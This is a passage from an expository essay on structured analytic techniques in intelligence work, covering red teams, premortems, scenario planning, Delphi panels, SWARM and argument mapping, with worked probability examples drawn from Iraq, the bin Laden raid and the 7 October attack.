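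Morell attributed the spread to people having different histories, even though they had the same information. Those who had lived through the mistake over Iraqi weapons trusted circumstantial evidence less. He told Obama that the circumstantial case on Iraq had been stronger than this one.

The Brier scores are 0.0025 for 95%, 0.16 for 60% and 0.36 for 40%, so the most sceptical reviewer did worst. It would be a mistake to conclude much from this. Suppose we treat each figure as a claim about how often evidence this good turns out to be right. Bin Laden's presence then favours the 95% claim over the 60% claim by only

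$$\frac{0.95}{0.60} \approx 1.6 \text{ to one,}$$

which is weaker than the evidence from the missing flying licence in the game-show puzzle. The low estimate may also have been useful to Obama. Even a 40% chance was a far better lead than the CIA had had for years, so he could see that the raid might be worth ordering even if the sceptics were right.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

Israel has had a standing red team for half a century. Israeli military intelligence set up its Department of Control in 1974, after a commission of inquiry recommended changes in response to Egypt's surprise attack the previous October. The department's nickname is Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite turned out to be true". According to the news magazine Al Majalla, it sees the same intelligence as the military's Research Branch and argues against whatever the branch concludes. Some well-known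 figures in Israeli security came out of the department. But its assessments rarely proved correct, constantly contradicting colleagues was not a good way to get promoted, and over the decades senior officers stopped listening to it.

The design itself partly caused this problem. A unit that always argues the opposite will warn of war whenever its colleagues expect calm, whether or not war is coming. Readers therefore learn nothing from the warning alone and have to judge the unit's arguments, which takes time and an open mind.

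Suppose instead that a red team objects only when it finds a serious weakness. It does this in 60% of the cases in which the consensus is wrong and in 15% of those in which the consensus is right. If the consensus is wrong one time in ten, the chance that it is wrong after an objection is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.15} \approx 31\%.$$

When this team objects, the chance that something is wrong triples, even before anyone reads the arguments. More than two-thirds of the team's objections would still be mistaken, so readers need to expect this and not treat it as failure. An AI critic set to object to everything would have the same weakness as the Israeli unit.

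In September 2023 the unit did issue a warning. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report about a letter the unit's head wrote that December. He recalled challenging the army's basic assessment that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted to keep things quiet. He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He made the case in notes on 21 and 26 September, which went to decision makers throughout the military and the political leadership. He also presented it at a yearly strategic review on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day, ten days before Hamas attacked on 7 October.

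The officer wrote the letter after the outcome was known, but he had sent the notes so widely that others could easily check his account of them. He was right about Hamas's intentions, but the passages quoted from the letter don't mention a date or a form of attack, and a "confrontation" could have meant another exchange of rockets and air strikes. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military's inquiries found the main failure, at every level, was not considering that Hamas might attempt a mass invasion.

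Others also gave general warnings. The head of the research division, whose assessments the unit exists to challenge, wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in March and July. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Intelligence Predicted Hamas Attack, Netanyahu Ignored Warning*, he warned that Israel's internal political crisis was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to risk action. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) counts two documents from military intelligence and two from Shin Bet, the domestic security service, that warned of war. So the red team seems to have added another general warning to others that had already changed little.

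A more specific warning also failed. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote to senior intelligence officers that a Hamas plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me", in an exchange that the Institute for Defense Analyses quotes. In the laboratory, sincere dissenters may persuade people better than assigned ones, but this sergeant was plainly sincere and still did not persuade the senior officers, perhaps because they were so sure of their view of Hamas.

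### Why the cases can't settle whether red teams work

A single case can refute a claim that something always works. The Israeli unit had some independence, full access and a wide readership, yet its warning had little effect, so those arrangements don't guarantee that a warning will make a difference. A case can also reveal a failure nobody had considered, such as choosing every team member from one side of a debate.

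But we can't learn from these three cases how often red teams help. People write about them because a superpower rivalry, a famous raid and a massacre made them important. Nobody writes an article about a red team that persuades some analysts to drop a bad paragraph, or about one that wastes their time. We also can't rerun 1976 without Team B to see what the estimate would have been.

There seems to be no published controlled trial of red teams in intelligence work. Artner and colleagues list the few relevant studies of structured techniques, none of which tests a red team. The experiments on devil's advocacy come closest, but a student reading out objections for half an hour is very different from a standing unit with its own staff and reputation. An agency could run a decent trial fairly cheaply by drawing lots to decide which draft papers go to its red team, then having people who don't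 know which papers were sent compare the final versions.

### How to hold a premortem

Most organisations can't maintain a red team, but nearly all of them can spare an hour for a premortem. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it, and Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the procedure. The four advisers who wanted tighter sanctions on Iraq in 2002 could have used it like this:

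1. The leader makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. She announces that it has failed spectacularly. It is now 2004, and the sanctions have been a disaster.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves. One adviser writes that smugglers kept the regime supplied. Another writes that Saddam had no weapons to give up.
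4. Starting with the person in charge of the plan, each reads out one reason that nobody has mentioned yet, and they keep going until the lists run out.
5. The person in charge goes through the combined list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

For the last step, *Pre-Mortem*, a handout from the US weather service, recommends that the team deal with the two or three most worrying items immediately, hold another meeting about the rest, and revisit the list every three or four months.

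A premortem lets people raise doubts that might look disloyal in an ordinary meeting, because the leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed and expects everyone to explain why. Klein describes a team developing software for air campaign planners. One member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention.

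The method may avoid part of the trouble with role-played dissent, since everybody has the same task and many of the objections will be sincere, but this is only a guess. The story about the laptops makes premortems look useful, but it comes from the method's inventor and doesn't cover the sessions that turned up nothing.

### The 30% claim

Klein's article cites one study, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Books and websites have repeated the figure since.

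Collins, in *The premortem*, went back to the study by Mitchell and colleagues and found that people produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't show that people identified reasons "correctly". Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three real dangers, or three reasons too vague or unlikely to be useful.

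A Saylor Academy textbook misstates the claim further by attributing the 30% to "imagining what could go wrong", which is close to the condition that did worse. The difference came from treating the outcome as certain, and a leader who only asks her team what might go wrong omits that step.

### What the trials measured

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins ran the best-known test of the premortem, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010). They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them among five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

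The trial measured confidence in the plan, not the plan's quality, so the drop doesn't show that the students judged it more accurately. The recovery could mean that the students had fixed the plan's main problems, or only that writing down some solutions made them feel better.

Quicker methods can also make people less confident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials fell significantly after two minutes of training. In one respect this is a better result than a drop in confidence alone, because measuring overconfidence requires knowing how often people are right. To be worth an hour of a team's time, a premortem therefore has to do more than lower confidence, by helping the team find problems and preferably fix them.

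The most encouraging trial of this is Gallop's comparison of premortems with brainstorming in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which Collins describes in detail. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to examine a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that already had a contact fuse. Senior academics then scored the teams' work without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

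Premortem teams found more quality risks and suggested better changes. The case was based on a real project whose planners had missed some serious dangers, and the premortem teams were more likely to spot those too. The trial therefore had something close to a known answer, which is rare in this field. But team members influence one another, so the useful sample is only about 20 teams rather than 101 people. Torpedo engineers also know a lot about how torpedoes fail, and a team guessing at Saddam's motives may not have similar knowledge to draw on.

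There is one sign that premortems improve performance in practice. In timed field exercises, 52 Army cadets, working in teams, committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they followed the usual military procedure, and their planning took no longer.

Most other recent experiments have again measured confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's plan for dealing with a computer security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure differed in confidence from those who did the unrelated task, so picturing just any definite outcome isn't enough. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference,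 but if the result holds up, an analyst could use the technique alone.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of studies, which tested 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, pursuing a health goal or solving anagrams. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

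These were individuals thinking about their own performance, with no colleagues to point out what they had missed, so the findings may not carry over to a team with a written plan. They do suggest that it is sensible to ask what the team could have done about each reason on the list. The four advisers can do nothing with "Saddam was irrational", but "We never found out what he was afraid of" gives them something to investigate. The same question would be useful for a list of failures written by an AI system, which can easily be long without giving anybody a reason to act.

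### Scenario exercises

A premortem supposes one future, in which the plan has failed, while in a scenario exercise planners describe several. A common method is to pick the two uncertainties that matter most and combine them. For Iraq in 2002, these might have been whether Saddam had banned weapons and whether the United Nations Security Council would stay united. Two possible answers to each make four futures. For each future, the planners write a short story about how it comes about, work out what it would mean for their plan, and list the early signs that it is happening.

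Scenarios were by far the most common structured technique in the intelligence papers that RAND reviewed. Companies also use them. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, cite a survey in which almost half of the Fortune 1000 companies did. They also mention the most famous success, at Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who wrote about scenario planning there, claimed that Shell's scenarios let its managers recognise the coming oil crisis of 1973 sooner than other oil companies did. A later history of the industry gives this some support, since Shell had been campaigning before the embargo for governments to agree on sharing oil in a crisis.

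Rollier and Turner tested whether it helps to write scenarios as history. They gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks, one with scenarios set in the future and one with scenarios written as if the events had already happened. Planners produced more ideas with the second kind, and raters gave their plans higher marks. This fits the finding by Mitchell and colleagues, whose study did not rate quality. But because every planner had scenarios, the experiment did not test whether scenarios are better than no scenarios.

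Rollier and Turner discuss an explanation from the organisational theorist Karl Weick for why the past tense might matter. When people treat an event as finished, they have to picture at least one way it could have come about, and this makes the event seem more sensible. That helps them plan for the event but makes it harder to judge how likely it is, because finding a story for an event doesn't make it any likelier.

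### How splitting an event inflates its probability

Artner and colleagues cite two experiments, described in a 2005 book by Philip Tetlock, in which developing scenarios made experts' predictions about the futures of Canada and Japan less accurate. As the experts considered more and more detailed possibilities, they gave too much probability to too many of them. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts who usually forecast best, apparently because they were more willing to take each scenario seriously.

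In a hypothetical example set in 2002, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Iraq will attack another country within two years. A colleague then asks her to consider which country it would attack first, with a vivid paragraph about each possible target.

| Iraq's first target | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| Israel, with missiles | 8% |
| Kuwait, with tanks | 7% |
| Iran, along the old front line | 5% |
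| Saudi Arabia's oil fields | 5% |
| Total | 25% |

None of these looks unreasonable. Each paragraph reminds her of something she wasn't thinking about before, and 5% feels small enough for an unlikely event. But together they imply that an attack is two and a half times as likely as she thought a few minutes earlier, although she has learned nothing new about Iraq. To be consistent with her first answer, the four would have to average 2.5%. The same unpacking effect pushed the totals above 100% in the Zuma trial, and here storytelling makes it stronger.

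Detail adds to the problem. If a story has four steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a probability of $0.7^4$, or about 24%. The story sounds likely because every step does. A convincing fifth step, also with a 70% chance, would make the story sound more likely while lowering its probability to about 17%.

We can calculate what the inflation costs. If an event has a true probability $q$ and someone says $p$, her average Brier score will be

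$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

If 10% was right, splitting the event up worsens the analyst's average score from 0.09 to about 0.11. If the true figure was 25%, it improves her score from 0.21 to about 0.19. Splitting an event therefore makes people more accurate if they were neglecting it, but less accurate if their estimate was already about right. Before 7 October, Israeli officers gave almost no thought to a mass invasion from Gaza, and a vivid scenario might have moved their estimate in the right direction. But a vivid scenario about some other attack, which never came, would have raised their estimate of that attack just as much.

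Dwelling on only one scenario can mislead people. *Backward planning*, a study of how people predict when they will finish a task, notes that they usually imagine a sequence of steps leading to success. They leave out whatever doesn't fit that sequence, so they finish later than they expected.

Heuer and Pherson replied to Tetlock that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may encounter, not to predict anything. Rollier and Turner take a similar view of what scenarios are for and propose judging a set of them by the number and quality of the ideas it produces.

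Heuer and Pherson's reply is fair as far as the purpose of scenarios goes. An official who has read about the four futures for Iraq may prepare for a split in the Security Council that she would otherwise have ignored, and her preparations could be worthwhile even if the split never comes. But she also has to decide how much to spend on each future, which requires some idea of how likely each one is. If the paper doesn't include probabilities, she will probably supply her own, with four vivid stories fresh in her mind. The reply would be more convincing if agencies had checked how such papers change readers' estimates, which would take little more than a short questionnaire before and after reading.

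Analysts can reduce the risk by estimating the whole before the parts. The analyst in the example would write down her 10% first and then divide it among the four targets, reserving some for countries not on the list. If a scenario convinces her that 10% was too low, she can raise it, but she has to say what she learned that justifies the change.

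## Pooling estimates and reasons

Red teams and premortems change what a group thinks about before it decides. An organisation can also ask several people for their own judgments and combine them. Numerical estimates are easy to average, though a plain average may not use everything they know. Combining their reasons takes more work, because somebody has to decide which ones belong in the final report.

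### How a Delphi panel works

In the Delphi technique, experts answer the same question several times without meeting, and between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial at the RAND Corporation. According to heise online's *Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. Their final answers ran from 167 to 360, though nobody has been able to check which was closest.

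Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, say that a Delphi panel needs anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary as the group's answer. For example, a facilitator in 2002 could have used such a panel to ask five analysts how many tonnes of chemical weapons Iraq had.

1. Each analyst answers privately. Since nobody will learn who gave which answer, a junior analyst can disagree with her boss, and the boss can change his mind without embarrassment.
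2. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, here 100 to 300 tonnes. In the classic version, analysts outside that range explain themselves anonymously. Analyst A writes that old nerve agent would have decayed by now. Analyst E writes that Iraq never accounted for everything it produced.
3. Everyone answers again, and may keep the same figure.
4. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, usually after two or three. The facilitator takes the median or mean of the last answers, with equal weight for everybody.

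| Analyst | First round (tonnes) | Second round (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 90 |
| C | 150 | 120 |
| D | 300 | 180 |
| E | 500 | 250 |
| Median | 150 | 120 |
| Mean | 214 | 132 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 480 | 230 |

Iraq turned out to have no stockpile, so the correct answer was close to zero. The second round reduced the median's error by a fifth, but it cut the gap between the analysts' estimates by more than half. An official who saw only the second round might have trusted the panel more than it deserved.

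### Why a second round can help

The invented figures follow a pattern that RAND found in real ones. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments in which students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After the students saw the first-round results, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time, but the improvements were small, and the students' answers converged much more than the gain in accuracy justified.

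A second chance to think does not seem to explain the improvement. In two experiments, students answered again without feedback, and their medians got worse at least as often as they got better.

Dalkey's explanation is that people who keep their first answers tend to be more accurate. In the Iraqi example, A is the closest to the truth and doesn't move. The others shift towards the group, which pulls the mean down from 214 to 132. Rowe and Wright found the same tendency in their own experiment, published in 1996. Convergence alone would not be enough, because if all five analysts had adopted the median of 150, they would have agreed perfectly and been no more accurate. If E had kept the first answer instead of A, the same process would have moved the group further from the truth.

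Dalkey also looked for ways to judge when to trust a panel. Choosing only the students who rated themselves most competent did not help, but the whole group's average self-rating and the spread of its first answers were both informative. On the questions where groups rated themselves highest, the median was typically off by about 15% when the answers were close together, and too high or too low by a factor of about 2.6 when they were widely spread.

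Agreement was a less reliable sign of accuracy after feedback. For the same spread of answers, groups made larger errors in the second round than in the first, because some people had moved towards the median without learning anything. Anyone running a Delphi panel should therefore keep the first-round answers and report their spread with the final figure.

### How shared errors limit a panel

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everybody makes. All five analysts in the example overestimated because each assumed that Iraq still had some chemical weapons.

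To see how much this matters, suppose each panellist's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two panellists have correlation $r$. We can think of each error as the sum of two parts. One part is the same for everyone and has variance $rs^2$. The other is different for each person and has variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging $n$ judgments divides the variance of the individual parts by $n$, as it did with the raters' independent errors. The shared part doesn't change. The variance of the average is therefore

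$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

The Spearman-Brown formula counted the part people had in common as quality, but here that shared part is error. Suppose one panellist's typical error (the standard deviation, $s$) is 100 tonnes. The typical error of the average is as follows.

| Correlation between errors | 5 panellists | 20 panellists | 100 panellists | Unlimited panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
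| 0 | 45 | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 66 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 82 | 79 | 78 | 77 |

With independent errors, going from five panellists to 100 cuts the error from 45 tonnes to 10. With a correlation of 0.6, the extra 95 people reduce it by only about four tonnes. An organisation would gain far more by keeping five panellists and choosing people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, which would reduce the error from 82 tonnes to 66. Even at 0.3, a panel of 100 is only about as good as three independent people. (Panels made of AI models have the same problem if the models make the same mistakes.)

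The students' errors seem to have been partly shared. Dalkey calculated how large the groups' errors would have been if the students' answers had been scattered around the truth, and the actual errors were larger.

Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 experts from different specialities, which fits the formula. They describe two experiments, one comparing panels of five, seven, nine and 11 people and the other comparing panels of three, seven and 11. Neither found a clear difference in accuracy. If the correlation between panellists' errors is 0.3, an increase from five panellists to 11 would reduce the typical error by only about 9%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

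The correlation is hard to know in practice. An agency can estimate it from past questions if it has kept each person's answers and later learned the truth. There may be no such record for a question about Saddam's motives. The agency can still ask whether its experts read the same reports, trained in the same place or share an assumption that none of them has checked.

### Delphi against averages and meetings

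In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted the experiments on Delphi's accuracy, which they discussed further in 2001. The plain average that Delphi is compared with comes from either a separate group or the same panel's first-round answers.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
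| Ordinary meeting | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

In one more study of meetings, Delphi did better on general-knowledge questions and worse on forecasts.

If Delphi and a plain average were equally good, and each study that favoured one of them were like a coin toss, Delphi would win at least 12 times out of 14 with probability

$$\frac{91+14+1}{2^{14}} \approx 0.6\%.$$

The same calculation for meetings gives an 11% chance of at least five wins out of six. So the evidence that Delphi is better than an average looks fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that it is better than a meeting.

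But the evidence is weaker than the count of 12 suggests. Only five of those studies reported a statistically significant improvement, and two of the five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi did better in most comparisons or by a margin that could have been due to chance. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. In one of these, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, but less accurate on questions outside them.

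A count of wins also leaves out how large they were. Rowe and Wright acknowledge that the gains are not always large and may not justify the time and expense. For an important estimate, though, a small improvement could easily be worth a few extra days.

Another weakness of the comparisons with meetings is that most of the experiments used students, who had little at stake and often knew little about the question. In a real meeting, people may know which colleague is usually right about Iraqi chemistry and give her opinion more weight, but they can't do this when the opinions are anonymous. Rowe and Wright mention this possibility but think it too speculative to change their advice.

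Dalkey describes a more realistic test by Campbell, in which graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that worked however they liked were more accurate on two. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face, which made most of the Delphi groups' answers worse but improved most of the other groups' answers. There were only four or five indices per group, so this could be chance. Or the Delphi groups may already have used most of what their members knew.

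### Sackman's criticism

RAND, which invented the Delphi technique, also published the harshest critique of it. After examining about 150 studies, Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi "basically an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". He recommended that companies and governments stop using it until experiments had validated it. He thought that the questions were often vague, that panellists gave snap answers to complex ones, and that many experts did no better than laymen. He also attributed the panellists' agreement to group suggestion rather than real consensus.

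Dalkey's results give the last objection considerable support, since his students' answers converged more than their accuracy justified. Sackman was also right that an organisation can't tell whether its panels are accurate unless it compares their answers with something outside the panel. Most uses of Delphi had been surveys about the distant future, which made such comparisons easy to neglect.

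Sackman's verdict on Delphi itself now looks too harsh. Most of the experiments that Rowe and Wright counted appeared after his report, and they generally favour Delphi over a plain average. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with alternatives such as asking one expert or holding a meeting, and it could still be better than those despite serious faults.

Rowe and Wright share his frustration with the research but draw a different conclusion. Many experiments use students, trivia questions and feedback without reasons. They compare this to testing whether dogs are faster than cats by racing a Pekinese. If they are right, the published results underestimate what a well-run panel of experts could do, but only trials with such panels could confirm that.

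### Should panellists exchange reasons?

In the Iraqi example, the most useful contribution was A's reason for thinking the stockpile was small. A facilitator who circulated only the median would have left that reason out.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reasons improve the estimates. At RAND, feeding back reasons did not make the students more accurate. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, between rounds, some people saw the group's averages, some saw its reasons and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons improved most. They changed their answers less often than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. People who saw averages made larger changes, which were not usually improvements.

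These results may be compatible. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has little to offer another student except another guess. Dalkey doubted that "piling opinion on opinion" would help for long, but he thought hard information might be different. A reason is more likely to help if it contains a fact that others don't know, as in the hidden-profile experiments, or exposes an assumption that they can check. Rowe and Wright advise facilitators to collect reasons from everyone, because two people can give the same figure for different reasons.

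Written feedback still leaves panellists unable to question one another. The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and a group using it goes through these steps:

1. Each expert looks into the question and makes a private estimate.
2. Everyone sees all the estimates, without names.
3. The group discusses why they differ, what the question means and what evidence there is. Nobody has to agree.
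4. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
5. The facilitator averages the second estimates.

The experts give their first estimates before anyone speaks, so those estimates keep whatever independence the experts had. The discussion can then correct misunderstandings, for instance if D was counting empty shells and the others were counting only chemical agent. The second estimate is private, so an expert who found the discussion unconvincing can disagree without having to argue.

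In the nominal group technique, people also make private estimates before and after a discussion. Rowe and Wright describe two studies in which it was more accurate than Delphi, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. These results don't show much advantage for discussion, perhaps because the most eloquent people have too much influence once it starts. They are also only indirect evidence about IDEA, whose facilitators may handle the discussion differently. A group could use IDEA to make sure that everyone has understood the question, without expecting it to be much more accurate than Delphi.

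### Questions with no correct answer to find

Organisations soon began using Delphi for questions of value as well as fact. For example, they asked managers to divide 100 points among a company's objectives. Dalkey suggested treating such answers as estimates of a correct answer if they were not arbitrary, converged after feedback, and were similar across similar groups.

A panel could pass all three tests simply because its members have similar values. Two panels of officials who had wanted to overthrow Saddam for years would probably have agreed with each other in 2002, and each would have converged quickly. Their agreement would reflect the views they already shared, so it would not be evidence that overthrowing him was right or was the best policy.

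Averaging can also hide important disagreement. Suppose five officials each divide 100 points between avoiding a war and removing Saddam, and give avoiding a war 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90 points. The average is 46, which looks like a moderate view that slightly favors removing him, but none of the five holds a view close to that. More rounds might bring them closer to 46, though Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when expressing personal values.

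Murray Turoff, an early advocate of wider uses for Delphi, designed the policy Delphi to map disagreements like this one. The facilitator recruits people with opposing views, who propose options, rate each one's desirability and feasibility, and give their arguments. In later rounds they see the ratings and the best arguments on each side, and judge how important and how sound those arguments are. The result is a list of options with the reasons people support or oppose them, and the facilitator doesn't try to produce a consensus.

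Suppose two officials both reject a plan that combines longer inspections with a guarantee against attack. One thinks the plan is desirable but not feasible, because Saddam would cheat. The other thinks it is feasible but undesirable, because Saddam would stay in power. Averaging their overall support for the plan would hide this difference in their reasons. Better intelligence about whether inspectors could catch cheating might change the first official's mind, but it would not address the second's objection.

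The studies that Rowe and Wright counted can't show whether policy Delphi works, because they measure the quality of pooled estimates, which policy Delphi isn't meant to produce. Researchers could instead give some officials the results of a policy Delphi and others the minutes of an ordinary meeting on the same subject, then ask each official to explain the opposing side's reasons. People on that side could judge whether the explanation was fair. This would test whether the policy Delphi had helped officials understand the disagreement, even though nobody could say which side was right.

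### Analysts drafting reports together

Most intelligence reports need an argument as well as an estimate, and arguments can't be combined by taking a median. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded research on this problem through a programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). The programme was meant to combine crowdsourcing with structured techniques so that analysts in different places could work together to weigh evidence, find gaps and challenge assumptions. It ended in February 2020.

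CREATE funded both the TRACE application and SWARM, the project behind the studies of the ICD 203 rating scale. Folkestad, Østerlund and colleagues write in *Crowd-Enhanced Technologies for Improving Reasoning and Solving Complex Problems* that SWARM began in 2017 and that its name stands for "Smartly-assembled Wiki-style Argument Marshaling". Its platform lets a group reason about a problem and draft a report online, using a technique the team invented called Contending Analyses.

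Van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the analysts produced using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were much better reasoned, with an effect size of $d = 1.37$. If scores for both kinds of report follow bell curves with the same spread, the average platform report would score higher than about 91% of the others.

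This is a very large effect for research on structured techniques, and it comes from working analysts rather than students. The main problem is that the platform, the group work and the technique all changed together, so it is hard to tell what caused the effect.

Group work alone could explain much of the improvement. Suppose five analysts each write a draft, and the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve. The best of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the group can recognise and submit that draft, its reports will be far better than a typical analyst's, even if nobody improves the draft. Real groups won't always choose the best draft, so the gain would be smaller. But they can also correct mistakes and add evidence, and they could do that in ordinary shared documents too.

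Researchers could separate the causes by adding two conditions. In one, groups of the same size would write reports together with their usual software. In the other, groups would use the platform without Contending Analyses. If the first condition did as well as the full system, agencies could keep their usual software. Comparing the second with the full system would show whether the technique contributes anything.

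The result also calls for caution because the platform's developers ran the trial and because it measured the quality of reasoning, which correlated only moderately with accuracy in the forced-choice study. The developers describe their result as early support for the approach.

IARPA cites a report called "Roadmap to Recovery" as an example of the SWARM platform's value. In 2020, roughly 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM for three weeks to compare ways of relaxing the country's COVID-19 restrictions. They delivered the report to the health minister and chief medical officer at the end of April. This suggests that a large group can use the platform to address a real policy question on a tight deadline. But no similar group wrote a report without SWARM, so the example doesn't show that the platform improved the advice.

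With 100 contributors, reading everyone's ideas becomes difficult. Folkestad and colleagues describe an experiment in which 66 online workers judged ideas from a large pool. Those who saw batches of similar ideas found the work less demanding, and were better at eliminating weak ideas, than those who saw random batches. Grouping related arguments before people judge them might therefore help, though a platform would still need to keep unusual arguments from being overlooked.

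### Training individuals with argument maps

Another way to improve pooled reasoning is to make each person better at it beforehand. In argument mapping, people draw the structure of an argument as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections below it. A simple map of the argument about Iraq's weapons might look like this:

- Iraq has banned weapons.
  - *Because* Iraq obstructs the inspectors, and (unstated) a government with nothing to hide would not obstruct them.
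    - *However*, Saddam may want his neighbours to believe he is armed.

The two claims after "because" belong together, since neither supports the conclusion without the other. Writing down the unstated claim shows where the argument is weak. The objection is to the assumption that only a guilty government would obstruct inspectors, not to the claim that Iraq obstructs them.

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton University. The students mapped arguments from philosophy papers, practised for at least ten hours a week and received detailed written feedback. Before and after the seminar, 105 of them and 56 first-year students who didn't take it completed versions of the logical reasoning section of the American law school admission test. Many of the 56 had wanted to take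 the seminar but couldn't get a place.

The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others about 0.5 more, a difference of $d = 0.71$. Part of this difference may arise because the seminar students had scored lower on the first test (15.9 against 17.4), and people with low scores tend to improve more when they retake a test. After Cullen and colleagues adjusted for the first scores, the seminar's advantage fell from 2.1 questions to 1.5. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure is about 0.7 to 2.3, so an advantage remains.

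The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a large philosophy lecture course. Both groups had read the same texts and written on the same topics. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding, with $d = 0.87$. The comparison was small and had only one grader, but it is evidence that the improvement wasn't confined to multiple-choice questions.

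The students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, and those who chose it may have been keener to improve. It is even less clear whether the maps themselves mattered, because seminar students also worked in small groups, had a lot of help from instructors and spent over 100 hours analysing arguments. The other students had no comparable training without diagrams, so comparing the two groups can't show how much such training would have achieved.

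Earlier studies of argument mapping also suggest that results depend on the test. In research reported to IARPA in 2013, students who took two tests improved only slightly on the law school test and about three times as much on a popular critical-thinking test. Cullen and colleagues consider the law school test much more reliable, which makes the larger gain on it in their own study more impressive. They had also begun laboratory experiments in which some people learn from diagrams and others from matching explanations in prose. Whether the diagrams themselves help would affect what an intelligence agency buys, since good teachers and regular feedback cost far more than mapping software.

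## Learning from strategic surprises

After a surprise attack or a war fought on mistaken intelligence, governments often set up a post-mortem inquiry into what went wrong. Several of the techniques described so far spread because an inquiry recommended them. From Pearl Harbor to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, reviewers have reached similar conclusions about how analysts go wrong. They may have found the real causes, but failures can also look alike to reviewers who already know the outcome.

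### What the inquiries blamed

The first official inquiry into Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor mainly blamed the two commanders in Hawaii. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued instead that American intelligence had many signs that Japan was preparing for war, but they lay among much more irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. Most of the signs also had several plausible explanations, and analysts tended to choose one that fitted the popular view that Japan would attack somewhere else.

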